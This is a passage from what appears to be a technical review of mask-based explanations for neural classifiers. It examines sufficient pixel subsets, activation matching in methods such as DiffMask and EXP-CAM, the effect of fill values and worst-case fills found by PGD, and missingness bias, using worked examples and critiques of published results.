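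The retraining result is weaker evidence than it may appear. A ResNet20 reaches 92.5% accuracy on full pictures, but 94.9% when it trains and tests on remnants selected by a ResNet18, and 92.1% on remnants selected by a VGG16. Its accuracy varies with the network that chose the pixels. This would be expected if the selection passes on the selecting network's answer, since the search kept whichever pixels supported that answer. On ImageNet, retraining on a random 10% of the pixels gives 64.5%, not far below the 71.4% for selected pixels.

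The experiments show that the subsets are sufficient, but not whether the network depends on them when it sees the whole image. Some indirect evidence suggests that it does. When Carter and colleagues trained networks with a random fifth of the pixels missing, the sufficient sets grew, and ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images rose from 75% to 80%. But set size is not a reliable warning sign in general. Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, while Kelly and colleagues, using other networks, found the opposite.

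A total variation penalty would have turned most of these scattered dots into a tidy patch on the pizza or the traffic light, but it would not have changed how the network responds to the dots.

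## Matching the classifier's internal activations

Pixels that are enough to keep a label may have little to do with how the classifier reached that label on the full image. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a task whose correct explanation is clear. A small network takes a row of digits and predicts whether one digit, such as 8, occurs more often than another, such as 1. It is correct more than 99% of the time, so it must count both. Yet an exhaustive search for the smallest sufficient part of the row always returns a single digit. A single 8 is a row with more 8s than 1s, so the answer stays the same, but the explanation omits all the 1s and the remaining 8s that the network counted.

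De Cao and colleagues call this *hindsight bias*. A feature may turn out to be dispensable even though the network used it. It also happens with a version of the language model BERT that picks the answer to a question out of a passage. For the question of where the Broncos practised before the Super Bowl, the search keeps little more than the answer, "Stanford University", and drops the question. Given only those two words, the network has almost nothing else to pick, but with the full passage it needed the question to choose among several places.

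One remedy is to compare *activations*, the values that the network's hidden units compute on the way to the output. The two-feature classifier $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ shows what this adds. We can write it as a network with two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1), \qquad f = h_1-h_2 .$$

On the full input $(1,1)$, the activations are $(2,1)$ and the output is 1. On feature 1 alone, the activations are $(1,0)$ and the output is still 1. A loss that depends only on the output is the same in both cases, but $h_2$, the unit that caps the output, has dropped from 1 to 0. The mean squared error between the two sets of activations is 1.

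Suppose this error has a weight of 1 in the loss and each kept feature adds $\lambda$. Any $\lambda$ below 1 keeps both features, although either one is sufficient. A larger $\lambda$ removes one of them but leaves the mismatch. So in this example no mask is both minimal and faithful to the internal computation.

### What activations record

Researchers were matching activations before they used them to train masks. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wanted to know how much of a photograph a network's activations still contain. They start from random noise and use gradient descent to find an image $x'$ with the same activations as the photograph $x$ at one layer:

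$$\min_{x'} \; \frac{\|\phi_\ell(x') - \phi_\ell(x)\|^2}{\|\phi_\ell(x)\|^2} + R(x') .$$

Here $\phi_\ell$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$, and $R$ penalises images that look unnatural. Dividing by $\|\phi_\ell(x)\|^2$ puts layers with large and small activations on a common scale. This technique is called *feature inversion*. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that several layers retain photographically accurate information. But they recovered five visibly different pictures from the 1,000 values just before the softmax, and these pictures were practically equivalent for the network.

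Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct images from a classifier's activations. It recovered colours and rough contours from the higher layers, and even from the class probabilities. If a layer still encodes the colour and position of the background, its activations will change when a mask removes the background, so matching them closely requires keeping pixels that have no bearing on the label.

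Late layers have the opposite weakness. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that it is easy to construct two images with drastically different content but nearly identical activations in the last hidden layer. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that inputs matched to a late layer of a single network are unrecognisable to people. Matching several networks at once can make the inputs recognisable, but it doesn't help explain one network, including any behaviour the others don't share. A masked photograph has less freedom than these synthetic inputs because every kept pixel has its original value. The choice of pixels still leaves plenty of freedom, though, since scattered dots can be enough for a network to classify CIFAR-10 pictures.

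The choice of layers is a compromise. Matching early layers constrains nearly every pixel of the explanation, while matching late layers adds little beyond matching the output. In most image classifiers, the scores are a linear function of the last hidden layer, so matching that layer exactly guarantees the same output, though different activations can also produce it.

### Earlier masks built on hidden layers

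Du, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, replaced the free image $x'$ with a masked version of the photograph, using a blur as the fill $z$:

$$\min_m \; \big\|\phi_\ell\big(m \odot x + (1-m)\odot z\big) - \phi_\ell(x)\big\|^2 + \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i .$$

The method matches activations at the last pooling layer before the fully connected ones, because later layers lose spatial information. On VGG-19, the main test network, the mask is a weighted sum of 512 channels from a nearby layer, enlarged to the size of the image. The optimiser therefore sets only 512 weights, which makes artefacts less likely than setting a separate value for every pixel.

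For a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, VGG-19 gives "African elephant" 95.3% and "zebra" 0.2%, but the mask that matches the activations covers both animals because the layer encodes the zebra whether or not it contributes to the label. Du and colleagues therefore optimise the mask for 70 more steps with a different loss, which raises the probability of one class on the part of the image the mask keeps, lowers it on the rest, and penalises the mask's area. This separates the elephant from the zebra. However, the new loss has no activation term, so the final mask may no longer match the activations.

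They mainly measure how often a box drawn from the map misses the object. This happens on 38.2% of ImageNet images, slightly more than for Dabkowski and Gal's amortised explainer. Building the mask from an earlier layer raised this error to as much as 54.0%. Neither figure indicates how well the activations match.

Another approach reads the mask from the hidden layers. *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability* (2019) feeds the frozen classifier's own features to a second network, which outputs the mask. De Cao and colleagues' method, DiffMask, does this layer by layer. At each layer a small predictor reads the hidden states computed so far and votes on whether to keep each word, and one vote to drop a word removes it. A learned vector fills the gap, and the language model then processes the masked input $\hat x$. Training looks for the fewest kept words that satisfy a limit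 $\epsilon$ on the change in output:

$$\min \sum_i \mathbf{1}[m_i \neq 0] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\hat x)\big) \le \epsilon ,$$

where $D$ is a divergence such as KL. A multiplier on the constraint adjusts itself during training, so nobody has to choose a price per word.

DiffMask reduces hindsight bias by restricting the information available to the predictor, without requiring activations to match. On the digit task, a predictor that reads only the input layer lacks the information to identify which digits the question is about, so it keeps them all. One layer later, it keeps exactly the 8s and 1s. De Cao and colleagues also worked out that the network must use the hidden states of every 8 and every 1. DiffMask's scores diverged from this correct answer by 0.00 on average, compared with 0.27 for both exhaustive search and Integrated Gradients.

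In the passage about the Broncos, DiffMask can discard the "Santa Clara Marriott", a place that is not the answer, only when it uses hidden states from after 13 to 16 of the network's 24 layers. For sentiment classification, dropping 46.3% of the words barely changed BERT's F1 score (38.3% against 37.9%).

The protection depends on training one predictor for many inputs. When De Cao and colleagues optimised a mask separately for each input, the results again resembled those of exhaustive search and showed the same bias. Any method that fits a mask to a single image, including the next one, can have the same problem.

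### Seven terms and one small network per image

Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, match several layers at once and keep that term in the loss until the end. The activation loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{act}} = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell \, d\big(\phi_\ell(x), \phi_\ell(e)\big),$$

with a weight $\alpha_\ell$ for each layer and a distance $d$, both applied to the activations after the ReLU. For convolutional layers they recommend the mean squared error. For linear layers they suggest the cosine distance, which compares only the direction of two vectors: if every activation in a layer falls by half, the cosine distance is zero, while the squared error is not. Their experiments use the squared error, at five layers in the case of ResNet-18. They don't give the weights $\alpha_\ell$ or say which five layers they chose, although the choice affects how much of the background a match requires.

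The full objective has seven terms:

$$L = \lambda_{\mathrm{act}} L_{\mathrm{act}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{CE}} L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}} L_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{area}} \|m\|_1 + \lambda_{\mathrm{bin}} \|m - m^2\|_1 + \lambda_{\mathrm{tv}} L_{\mathrm{tv}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{rob}} L_{\mathrm{rob}} .$$

The two output terms follow the activation term, and the penalties on area, fractional values and roughness come next. The last term, $L_{\mathrm{rob}}$, is the cross-entropy of the label when random noise fills the removed pixels.

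A *U-Net* produces the mask. This is a network that compresses an image to a coarse summary and expands it back to full size, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. Training for one photograph goes as follows:

1. Run the photograph through the frozen classifier and store its activations, probabilities and label.
2. Start a small U-Net with random weights. It takes the photograph and outputs a mask, which a threshold turns into zeros and ones.
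3. Run the masked photograph through the classifier, once with zeros and once with noise in the gaps, and compute the seven terms.
4. Send the gradient back through the classifier to the U-Net, using the straight-through estimator at the threshold, and update only the U-Net.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the updated mask.

This takes seconds and requires a new U-Net for each photograph. Because the method runs the classifier for every explanation, it would at least have a chance of finding a planted shortcut like the white circle on the sunglasses.

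Suhail and colleagues apply it to five kinds of ImageNet classifier and to a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The mask for the Swiss herding dog keeps 5% of the image, and the mask for a lone otter keeps about 2%, mostly the face and fur. For a picture with several otters, they obtain separate explanations that each select one animal. On MNIST the masks keep 1–2% of the pixels, or roughly 8 to 16 out of 784, and preserve both the label and the confidence.

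The most useful results are explanations of the classifier's mistakes. Suhail and colleagues use the first version of the method to explain why ResNet-18 labelled a wooden toilet seat "paint brush". The mask covers the decorative print on the seat. For a stinkhorn mushroom labelled "goldfish", the mask includes the fungus and some of the background. These masks suggest a cause that a person could test, for example by painting over the print.

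In another picture, the mask covers a dog and its leash. Suhail and colleagues call this shortcut learning, because dogs in the training photographs often wear leashes. They may be right, but the mask shows only that the dog and leash together are enough for the classifier to produce its label. A loss with an activation term can also keep the leash because some layer encodes it, as happened with the zebra in Du and colleagues' mask. Removing only the leash and checking the label would have shown whether the classifier needs it.

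In one experiment, training with only the matching losses produced a mask that keeps nearly the whole image, so minimality comes entirely from the mask penalties. We should expect this, because the full image reproduces its own activations and probabilities exactly, and only the cross-entropy could improve if anything were removed.

Suhail and colleagues do not report the more informative experiment, which would remove the activation term and keep the other six. The nearest substitute is in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026), which trains a classifier and a mask generator together on small photographs. One of its five terms is the squared error between the classifier's embeddings (its final internal summary) of the masked and the full image. Without this term, accuracy on masked images fell from 67.19% to 65.26%. The insertion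 score, which is higher when adding pixels back in the mask's order quickly restores the class probability, fell from 61.06 to 59.16. The masks looked much the same. The effect in EXP-CAM could be larger or smaller, because its classifier is frozen and cannot adapt to the mask as Formby and colleagues' classifier can.

Trędowicz and colleagues found that, for a frozen classifier, masks cover different regions depending on whether they preserve a class probability or an internal representation. It is unknown how much the internal target matters when six other terms, including a heavy penalty on area, affect the same mask.

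### The output changes too

A low activation loss would be good evidence that the explanation reproduces the classifier's computation, but Suhail and colleagues never report its value for a finished mask. When 95% of a photograph is black, most positions in an early layer receive no image content, so their activations cannot match those for the full photograph. Late layers could match better, but we can check only the output, for which Suhail and colleagues give some figures.

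On the full photograph of the herding dog, ResNet-18's confidence is 0.26. On the explanation it is 0.53. These two numbers are enough to put a lower limit on the KL divergence, whatever happened to the other 999 classes. Write $p$ and $q$ for the probabilities on the full image and on the explanation, and $y$ for the label. If we lump all the other classes into one, their combined probability is $1-p_y$ on the full image and $1-q_y$ on the explanation. Merging classes can only lower the divergence (this is the log-sum inequality), so

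$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) \;\ge\; p_y \log\frac{p_y}{q_y} + (1-p_y)\log\frac{1-p_y}{1-q_y} .$$

For the dog this gives

$$0.26 \log\frac{0.26}{0.53} + 0.74 \log\frac{0.74}{0.47} = -0.185 + 0.336 \approx 0.15 \text{ nats},$$

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The divergence equals this limit only if all the other classes shrink in proportion, and otherwise it is higher. An explanation that preserved the output would have a divergence of zero. This one preserved the label and doubled its probability.

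The two output terms reward such a rise, and their weights determine how large a rise they favour. Their weighted sum is lowest at

$$q_y = \frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\, p_y}{\lambda_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}} .$$

Suhail and colleagues publish the weights for several photographs, so we can compare this target with the confidence they obtained.

| Photograph | Confidence, full image | Target set by the output terms | Confidence, explanation | KL divergence, at least |
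|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zucchini | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Granny Smith apples | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Jackfruit | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Window shade | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Basketball | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.0005 |

For three of the five pictures, the explanation's confidence is within 0.04 of the target. For the apples, the cross-entropy has about 16 times the weight of the KL divergence, so the KL term has almost no influence. For the basketball picture, the confidence barely changes, though it had little room to rise.

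Part of the rise may come from the removal of irrelevant background, as Suhail and colleagues believe. Measuring the rise again with the cross-entropy weight set to zero would show how much. Carter and colleagues saw a similar rise on their 5% subsets of CIFAR-10 images, where average confidence rose by 0.012 to 0.035 depending on the network, and they treated it as a symptom of severe overinterpretation. Higher confidence on a fragment does not by itself show that the fragment is a good explanation.

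*EXP-CAM* also goes too far in calling its minimal explanations "guaranteed to replicate the model's behavior", because all seven terms are penalties that the optimiser trades off against one another. Checking the label of the finished mask would show whether the label is preserved for that one fill, but not whether the activations match or a smaller mask exists. Suhail and colleagues leave formal guarantees of minimality to future work.

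Exhaustive search is possible on short sentences, so the result of a gradient search can be compared with the true minimum. De Cao and colleagues optimised a mask for each sentence of up to 25 words, using gradients through random on/off masks. They found the true optimum for 33% of the sentences, and photographs have thousands of times as many features.

### Necessity and hand-set weights

The abstracts of the first version and of *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation and Circuit Discovery*, a combined paper listed at NeurIPS, also claim "necessity". But the loss has no term for the classifier's output when the explanation is masked and the rest is kept, which is how Kelly and Chockler test necessity. In the zucchini photograph, for example, the mask selects one of several zucchinis. Removing that zucchini leaves the others, so the classifier might well still predict "zucchini".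 Dabkowski and Gal, and Du and colleagues, both include a term for the rest of the image. Adding one here would require one more pass through the classifier per step.

The weights raise a different problem. In the comparison with Grad-CAM, each photograph has its own set of seven. The area weight ranges from 5.3 for the jackfruit to 80 for the window shade, and on EfficientNet alone from 15 to 80. (The formula for area is a sum over pixels, but these values make sense only if the code takes an average. With a sum, a 5% mask of a 224 × 224 image would cost about 37,600 at a weight of 15, and the empty mask would win easily.)

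Suhail and colleagues consider the adjustable weights an advantage. They argue that Grad-CAM gives one fixed map, while their method can give several explanations of different sizes. A photograph often does have several explanations, but in an audit somebody has to decide which one to report. If a person adjusts the weights until the mask looks right, its appearance is no longer evidence about the classifier. MNIST is a better test in this respect because the method uses one set of weights for every digit.

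The comparison uses five photographs. For a house finch, Grad-CAM highlights the beak and some background, while the mask follows the bird. For a window shade with a bird in front of it, Grad-CAM highlights both, while the mask keeps only the shade. A second set of five photographs compares the masks with attention maps from a vision transformer, which show how strongly the network's internal summary draws on each patch. The attention maps spread over red patches near a basketball hoop and over the sea around an aircraft carrier, while the masks keep the hoop and the ship.

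The masks are smaller and sharper than the Grad-CAM and attention maps, but their loss includes area and smoothness, and neither Grad-CAM nor attention is designed to find a sufficient set. A fair comparison would keep an equal number of the highest-ranked pixels from each map and check which selections preserve the label. In one picture, the transformer classifies a charger as a radio with 0.28 confidence. The explanation raises the confidence to 0.91, presumably still for "radio", since the loss preserves the predicted label. Suhail and colleagues count this as a success because the mask isolates the real object, but the classifier now assigns more confidence to a wrong answer.

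The MNIST comparison has a similar mismatch. It compares 1–2% masks with larger *abductive explanations*, which come with a proof that no change to the removed pixels can alter the label. Preserving the label when those pixels are replaced with zeros or random noise is a much weaker requirement, so the masks can be smaller without being more precise.

### Med-CAM: four medical datasets

*Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2026) uses the same seven terms on medical images. It tests a different classifier on each of four datasets: breast tissue slides (BACH), skin lesions (HAM10000), retinal photographs (IDRiD) and brain MRI scans. The classifiers' accuracy ranges from 79% to 89%. The paper shows a handful of pictures from each dataset. The masks follow the outlines of skin lesions closely, and on a brain scan with a tumour, the mask keeps the tumour and the swelling around it.

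In this paper, the weights on activation matching, minimality and robustness no longer change from image to image. Their ratio is 10:100:10 for the tissue slides and 10:150:20 for the skin lesions. Average confidence rises from 85% to 96% on the slides and from 75% to 93% on the lesions. Because the KL divergence is convex, the same lower limit applies to averages, so the mean divergence is at least 0.09 nats for the slides and 0.16 nats for the lesions.

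The rise in confidence would be a reason for caution in a clinic, although Suhail and colleagues present it as an improvement. If the mask preserves the label, the diagnosis is as likely to be right as before. The tissue classifier is right 89% of the time, so if the averages cover typical test images, its confidence goes from slightly too low to clearly too high. The paper doesn't give how many images the averages cover, and the comparison with Grad-CAM again consists of pictures.

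The mask for the healthy brain scan keeps the outer boundary of the brain and some central tissue. But "healthy" describes the whole scan, and a tumour in the removed part should change the label. A small region can be sufficient for "healthy" only because the fill contains no tumour. When a label depends on the absence of something, a minimal explanation with a blank fill shows little about what the classifier checked.

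### Reading a circuit from the explanation

*EXP-CAM* goes on to use the explanation to find a *circuit*, a small set of internal channels and connections that carries the decision. The procedure needs no further training. It runs the explanation through the classifier and gives each channel $c$ an energy,

$$E_c = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \phi_\ell(e)_{c,i,j}^2} \; ,$$

then keeps the $k$ channels with the highest energy in each block. A connection from channel $s$ to channel $d$ in the next layer gets the score $\|W_{d,s}\|_1 E_s$, the total size of its weights times the energy of its source. A connection from feature $h_j$ in the last hidden layer to the class $y$ gets $|W_{y,j}|\,|h_j|$. A variant also uses gradients from the class score, to find channels whose changes would affect the output most.

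Suhail and colleagues describe this as a bridge between explaining the input and studying a network's internal mechanisms. The idea is attractive because an image with 95% of its pixels removed activates fewer channels and gives a simpler graph, and because reading off the graph takes little compute. But the graph is small mainly because the procedure keeps only $k$ channels per block, and Suhail and colleagues do not test whether those channels are enough to produce the label. A direct test would switch off all the other channels and run the classifier again. They cite earlier work that finds circuits by intervening on activations, but they don't intervene on any themselves.

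The scores also ignore signs. In the two-unit network from the start of this section, the full input gives $h_1 = 2$ with weight $+1$ and $h_2 = 1$ with weight $-1$. The procedure scores these connections 2 and 1, as if both raised the output, although $h_2$ lowers it. On the explanation that keeps only feature 1, $h_2$ is zero and is left out of the circuit. Running the full input through the remaining circuit then gives 2 instead of 1, because the unit that caps the output is missing.

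Activation matching ought to help here, because if the explanation produced the same activations as the full image, the circuit would be the same too. For the herding dog, Suhail and colleagues draw both graphs side by side and point out that the explanation's graph shows only the dominant pathways. They mean this as a strength, but the simpler this graph is than the full image's, the further the activations are from a match.

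## What replaces the removed part of the input

An explanation that keeps 5% of a photograph leaves the other 95% of the classifier's input to the fill, so the fill can decide whether the explanation is sufficient at all. The three-feature classifier from the discussion of the area penalty is small enough to check by hand. Its label is positive when

$$z = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 - 2$$

is above zero. On the full input $(1,1,1)$, $z$ is 4.

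| Values of the removed features | Smallest sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| 0 | {1} |
| 0.5 | the empty set |
| −1 | {1, 2} |
| Random between 0 and 1, label kept at least 95% of the time | {1} and {2} |
| The worst values within 0.5 of the input | the empty set |
| The worst values within 1 of the input | {1} |
| The worst values within 2 of the input | {1, 2} |

The classifier and the input are the same in every row. With a fill of 0.5, $z$ is 1 even if we keep no features. With a fill of −1, keeping only feature 1 gives $3-2-1-2=-2$, so the predicted label changes. The claim that feature 1 is sufficient is therefore incomplete without the fill value.

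Filling with zeros, like any other choice of fill, affects which pixels the explanation keeps. If a pixel already equals the fill value, masking it doesn't change the classifier's input, so an area penalty always removes it. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* that a black fill favours bright pixels, and that explanations optimised with it often leave out dark objects, such as a dark dog.

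### Fixed, random and worst-case fills

Baseline sufficiency, the version with one fixed fill, has served as the definition so far. Bassan and colleagues define the other two kinds as follows. Write $y$ for the label of the full input. A set $S$ has *probabilistic sufficiency* if

$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal D}\big[\arg\max_j f(x_S; z_{\bar S})_j = y \;\big|\; z_S = x_S\big] \ge 1-\delta ,$$

where $\mathcal D$ is a distribution over inputs and $\delta$ is the failure rate we are willing to accept. The condition $z_S = x_S$ means that the fill may depend on the features we keep, as it would if a generative model painted in the rest of a photograph. The set has *robust sufficiency* if

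$$\arg\max_j f(x_S; z_{\bar S})_j = y \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z-x\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The inputs $z$ that satisfy this limit form a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$. With $p = \infty$, the usual choice for images, the value of each removed pixel can change by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others.

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, write the fill into the definition of an explanation itself. Theirs is the smallest mask that satisfies

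$$\mathbb E_{q \sim \mathcal Q}\, \big\| f\big(m \odot x + (1-m)\odot q\big) - f(x) \big\|_1 \le \eta .$$

This limits the average change in all the class probabilities, not only the risk of the label changing. The fill distribution $\mathcal Q$ must not depend on the input, so the fill cannot be a blurred copy of the photograph.

One loss can enforce all three kinds of sufficiency:

$$L_{\mathrm{suf}} = -\log f(x_S; z_{\bar S})_y .$$

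For baseline sufficiency, $z$ stays fixed throughout training. For probabilistic sufficiency, each training step draws a new $z$. For robust sufficiency, each step first searches for the $z$ that maximizes the loss, then updates the mask (or the classifier, if it is also being trained) to lower the loss on that $z$.

The usual search is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. It starts at a random point in the ball and repeats

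$$z_{\bar S} \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\Big( z_{\bar S} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{z_{\bar S}} L_{\mathrm{suf}}\big)\Big).$$

PGD moves each removed pixel by a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ returns it to the ball if it has left. The kept pixels stay fixed. In the small example with $S=\{1\}$ and $\epsilon = 1$, PGD lowers features 2 and 3 to 0, where $z$ is 1 and the label is unchanged.

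That example is linear, so PGD finds the true worst case. In a deep network, PGD may stop at a fill that is bad but not the worst. Bassan and colleagues use PGD in sufficient subset training, which teaches a classifier to output a sufficient set along with its label. They set $\epsilon = 0.12$ and take ten steps of 0.01, so a pixel can move by at most 0.1. Its allowed range is 0.24 wide, so many pixels cannot reach the worse end of their range from a random start.

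Hsieh and colleagues avoid choosing $\epsilon$. They measure the smallest change to the removed features that alters the label, and look for the set of kept features, of a given size, that makes this distance as large as possible. In the small example, the distance is 4/3 if we keep feature 1, 1 if we keep feature 2 and 0.8 if we keep feature 3, so {1} is the best set of size one. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance. If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, and only a proof over the whole ball can rule that out.

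Such proofs require a lot of computation. Even checking whether a single set is robustly sufficient is as hard as verifying a network's robustness. Bassan and colleagues show that finding the smallest such set is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

### A hundred random fills

The noise term in the loss of Suhail and colleagues is a version of the probabilistic loss, with Gaussian noise $r$ as the fill:

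$$\tilde e = m \odot x + (1-m)\odot r, \qquad L_{\mathrm{rob}} = -\log f(\tilde e)_y .$$

They reason that the kept pixels must contain all the evidence for the decision, so "arbitrary perturbations to the complement should not alter the outcome". Replacing the other pixels with random noise tests a much weaker claim, that random perturbations don't alter the outcome.

Suppose we draw 100 fresh fills for a finished mask and the label stays the same for all of them. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{100}$, which falls to 0.05 at $p = 0.0295$. We can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. With 1,000 fills and no failures, the limit falls to about 0.3%, but it never reaches zero. The limit applies only to fills from the same noise distribution, and the test can't include fills that the optimiser used to fit the mask.

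In high dimensions, an explanation can pass every test with random fills and still lack robust sufficiency, because a worst-case fill can change the label. Suppose 10,000 pixels are removed, each with a weight of 0.01 in the score that decides the label. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by 0.1. If the kept pixels give the label a margin of 1, a random fill changes the label with a probability below $10^{-21}$. But an adversary who moves every pixel in the direction that reduces the margin shifts the score by 10, which is enough to change the label.

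Independent noise also looks like television static. It never contains a second zucchini or a tumour, so a label that stays the same when static fills the removed part could still change with a realistic background.

Suhail and colleagues also say that the noise term discourages masks that exploit background cues or artefacts of the training data. The term discourages reliance on anything outside the mask, but the noise doesn't alter a shortcut inside it, such as the dog's leash. If the shortcut helps the classifier, the term even rewards keeping it.

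### When nothing at all is sufficient

Robust sufficiency seems to be the strictest of the three definitions because it allows no exceptions, but how strict it is depends on the size of the ball. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an $\epsilon$ of 0.12 keeps the white strokes of a handwritten digit at 0.88 or above and the black background at 0.12 or below. However an attacker alters the "removed" pixels within these limits, a person can still read the digit, and the classifier can probably still classify it correctly.

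Bassan and colleagues trained three classifiers on MNIST digits, one for each kind of fill, and tested the resulting explanations on all three. The random and worst-case fills both stayed close to the original image.

| Fill during training | Pixels kept | Label survives PGD | Label survives random fills | Label survives zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case within 0.12 | 1.42% | 99.28% | 99.32% | 11.82% |
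| Random | 0.65% | 98.85% | 99.11% | 8.16% |
| Zeros | 23.69% | 98.91% | 98.38% | 96.52% |

The explanations in the first row keep about 11 of 784 pixels. When the other pixels are set to zero, the classifier gives the same label only about as often as random guessing among ten digits would, so these explanations are less reliable than they look. An explanation needs about 186 pixels to preserve the label on this black background.

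The choice of fill also affects explanations for larger inputs. On ImageNet, random fills within 0.12 led to explanations containing 0.07% of the pixels, or about 35 in a 224 × 224 photograph. On CIFAR-10, the average explanation covered 9.4% of the picture with random fills within 0.12 and 50.75% with random fills over the full range of pixel values. Even the larger explanations kept the label in only 15.95% of cases. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, explanations trained with a blank token as the fill kept the label 95.88% of the time with that fill but only 44.81% with random words.

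Bassan and colleagues also ran three existing explanation methods on an ordinary MNIST classifier. The average explanation size ranged from 2.35% to 40.36% of the pixels, yet all three methods kept the label against PGD in about 98% of cases. Size should matter more than that if the kept pixels were preserving the label. Either the classifier withstands this attack on most digits even with no pixels kept, or the attack is too weak to find the failures. The comparison doesn't include the score of the empty set, which would show how much the kept pixels contribute.

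If no change within the ball alters the label, the empty set is sufficient, and no other set can be minimal. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) state this in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* for explanations restricted to a distance, which *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) defined earlier. Their example is a classifier that returns class 1 when $0 < x_1 < 2$ and $4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3$, with the input $(1,1,1)$. If the features can take any value, the explanation needs all three. If the changes can add up to at most 1, it needs only the first feature. If they can add up to at most 0.5, the label cannot change, and the explanation is empty.

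If no small change to the input alters the label, no features need to be held fixed, so the empty set is a correct explanation under this definition, but it doesn't show what the classifier recognised. A shorter explanation also doesn't imply a simpler decision, because making a classifier more robust shrinks its explanations even if it still uses the same features. Training for robust sufficiency can have this effect, since the loss falls whether the classifier learns to ignore small changes or the mask selects the right pixels.

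A larger ball reduces the problem but creates another. Bassan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon$ up to 0.5, and at that value the explanations covered 32% of the image, the label stayed the same under PGD in only 68% of cases, and the classifier's accuracy was 14 points lower. Once the ball includes every possible image, the fill can contain a clear picture of another class, which the explanation has to outweigh.

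### Inputs unlike the training data

A fill that removes the evidence usually produces an input unlike anything in the training data. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) ask why this should matter, since the classifier still gives an answer on the masked input and, for one trained classifier, the masking certainly caused the change.

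They reply that people take an explanation to describe what the classifier learned from data. Suppose we train BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, and explain a decision by replacing the word with BERT's mask token. That token never occurred in the sentiment data, so the classifier's output on it depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. An explanation based on that output partly describes the effects of those weights and settings.

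Hase and colleagues tested how much the replacement matters by training ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, on two text tasks. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random in five different ways and recorded the fall in accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or blocked the model's attention to the removed words. When the same words were removed, replacing them with vectors of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token.

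They then trained BERT on masked inputs as well as full ones. Each training batch included a second copy of every text, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random. Accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacements almost disappeared. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

The extra training made good explanations harder to find. On SNLI, a random search through word subsets found explanations on which the ordinary classifier was 1.5 points more confident than on the full text. After the extra training, the best subsets of the same sizes left the classifier 15.4 points less confident than on the full text. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find subsets that push confidence to an extreme. This strengthens the doubts about the scattered CIFAR-10 pixels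 that kept a network 99% confident.

### Crossword puzzles and healthy brains

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, ran the corresponding test on images. They removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, either at random, most salient first or least salient first. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but left them out for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, because a transformer can process an incomplete set of patches.

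Blacking out parts of an image can push a classifier's predictions towards particular classes, which Jain and colleagues call *missingness bias*. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. The transformer labelled it "flatworm" in two of the three cases and "sea slug" in the third. With half of each picture removed, ResNet-50's predictions across the whole collection shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the picture was black, its labels had little to do with the original ones, even when the least salient patches were removed first.

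The bias affects explanations too. LIME's explanations of ResNet-50 depended on the colour used to hide regions. Across eight colours, its highest-ranked patches agreed barely more than randomly chosen patches would. Jain and colleagues also optimised masks by Fong and Vedaldi's method, on a 14 × 14 grid with a black fill. Blacking out the patches these masks ranked highest changed ResNet-50's label no faster than blacking out random patches.

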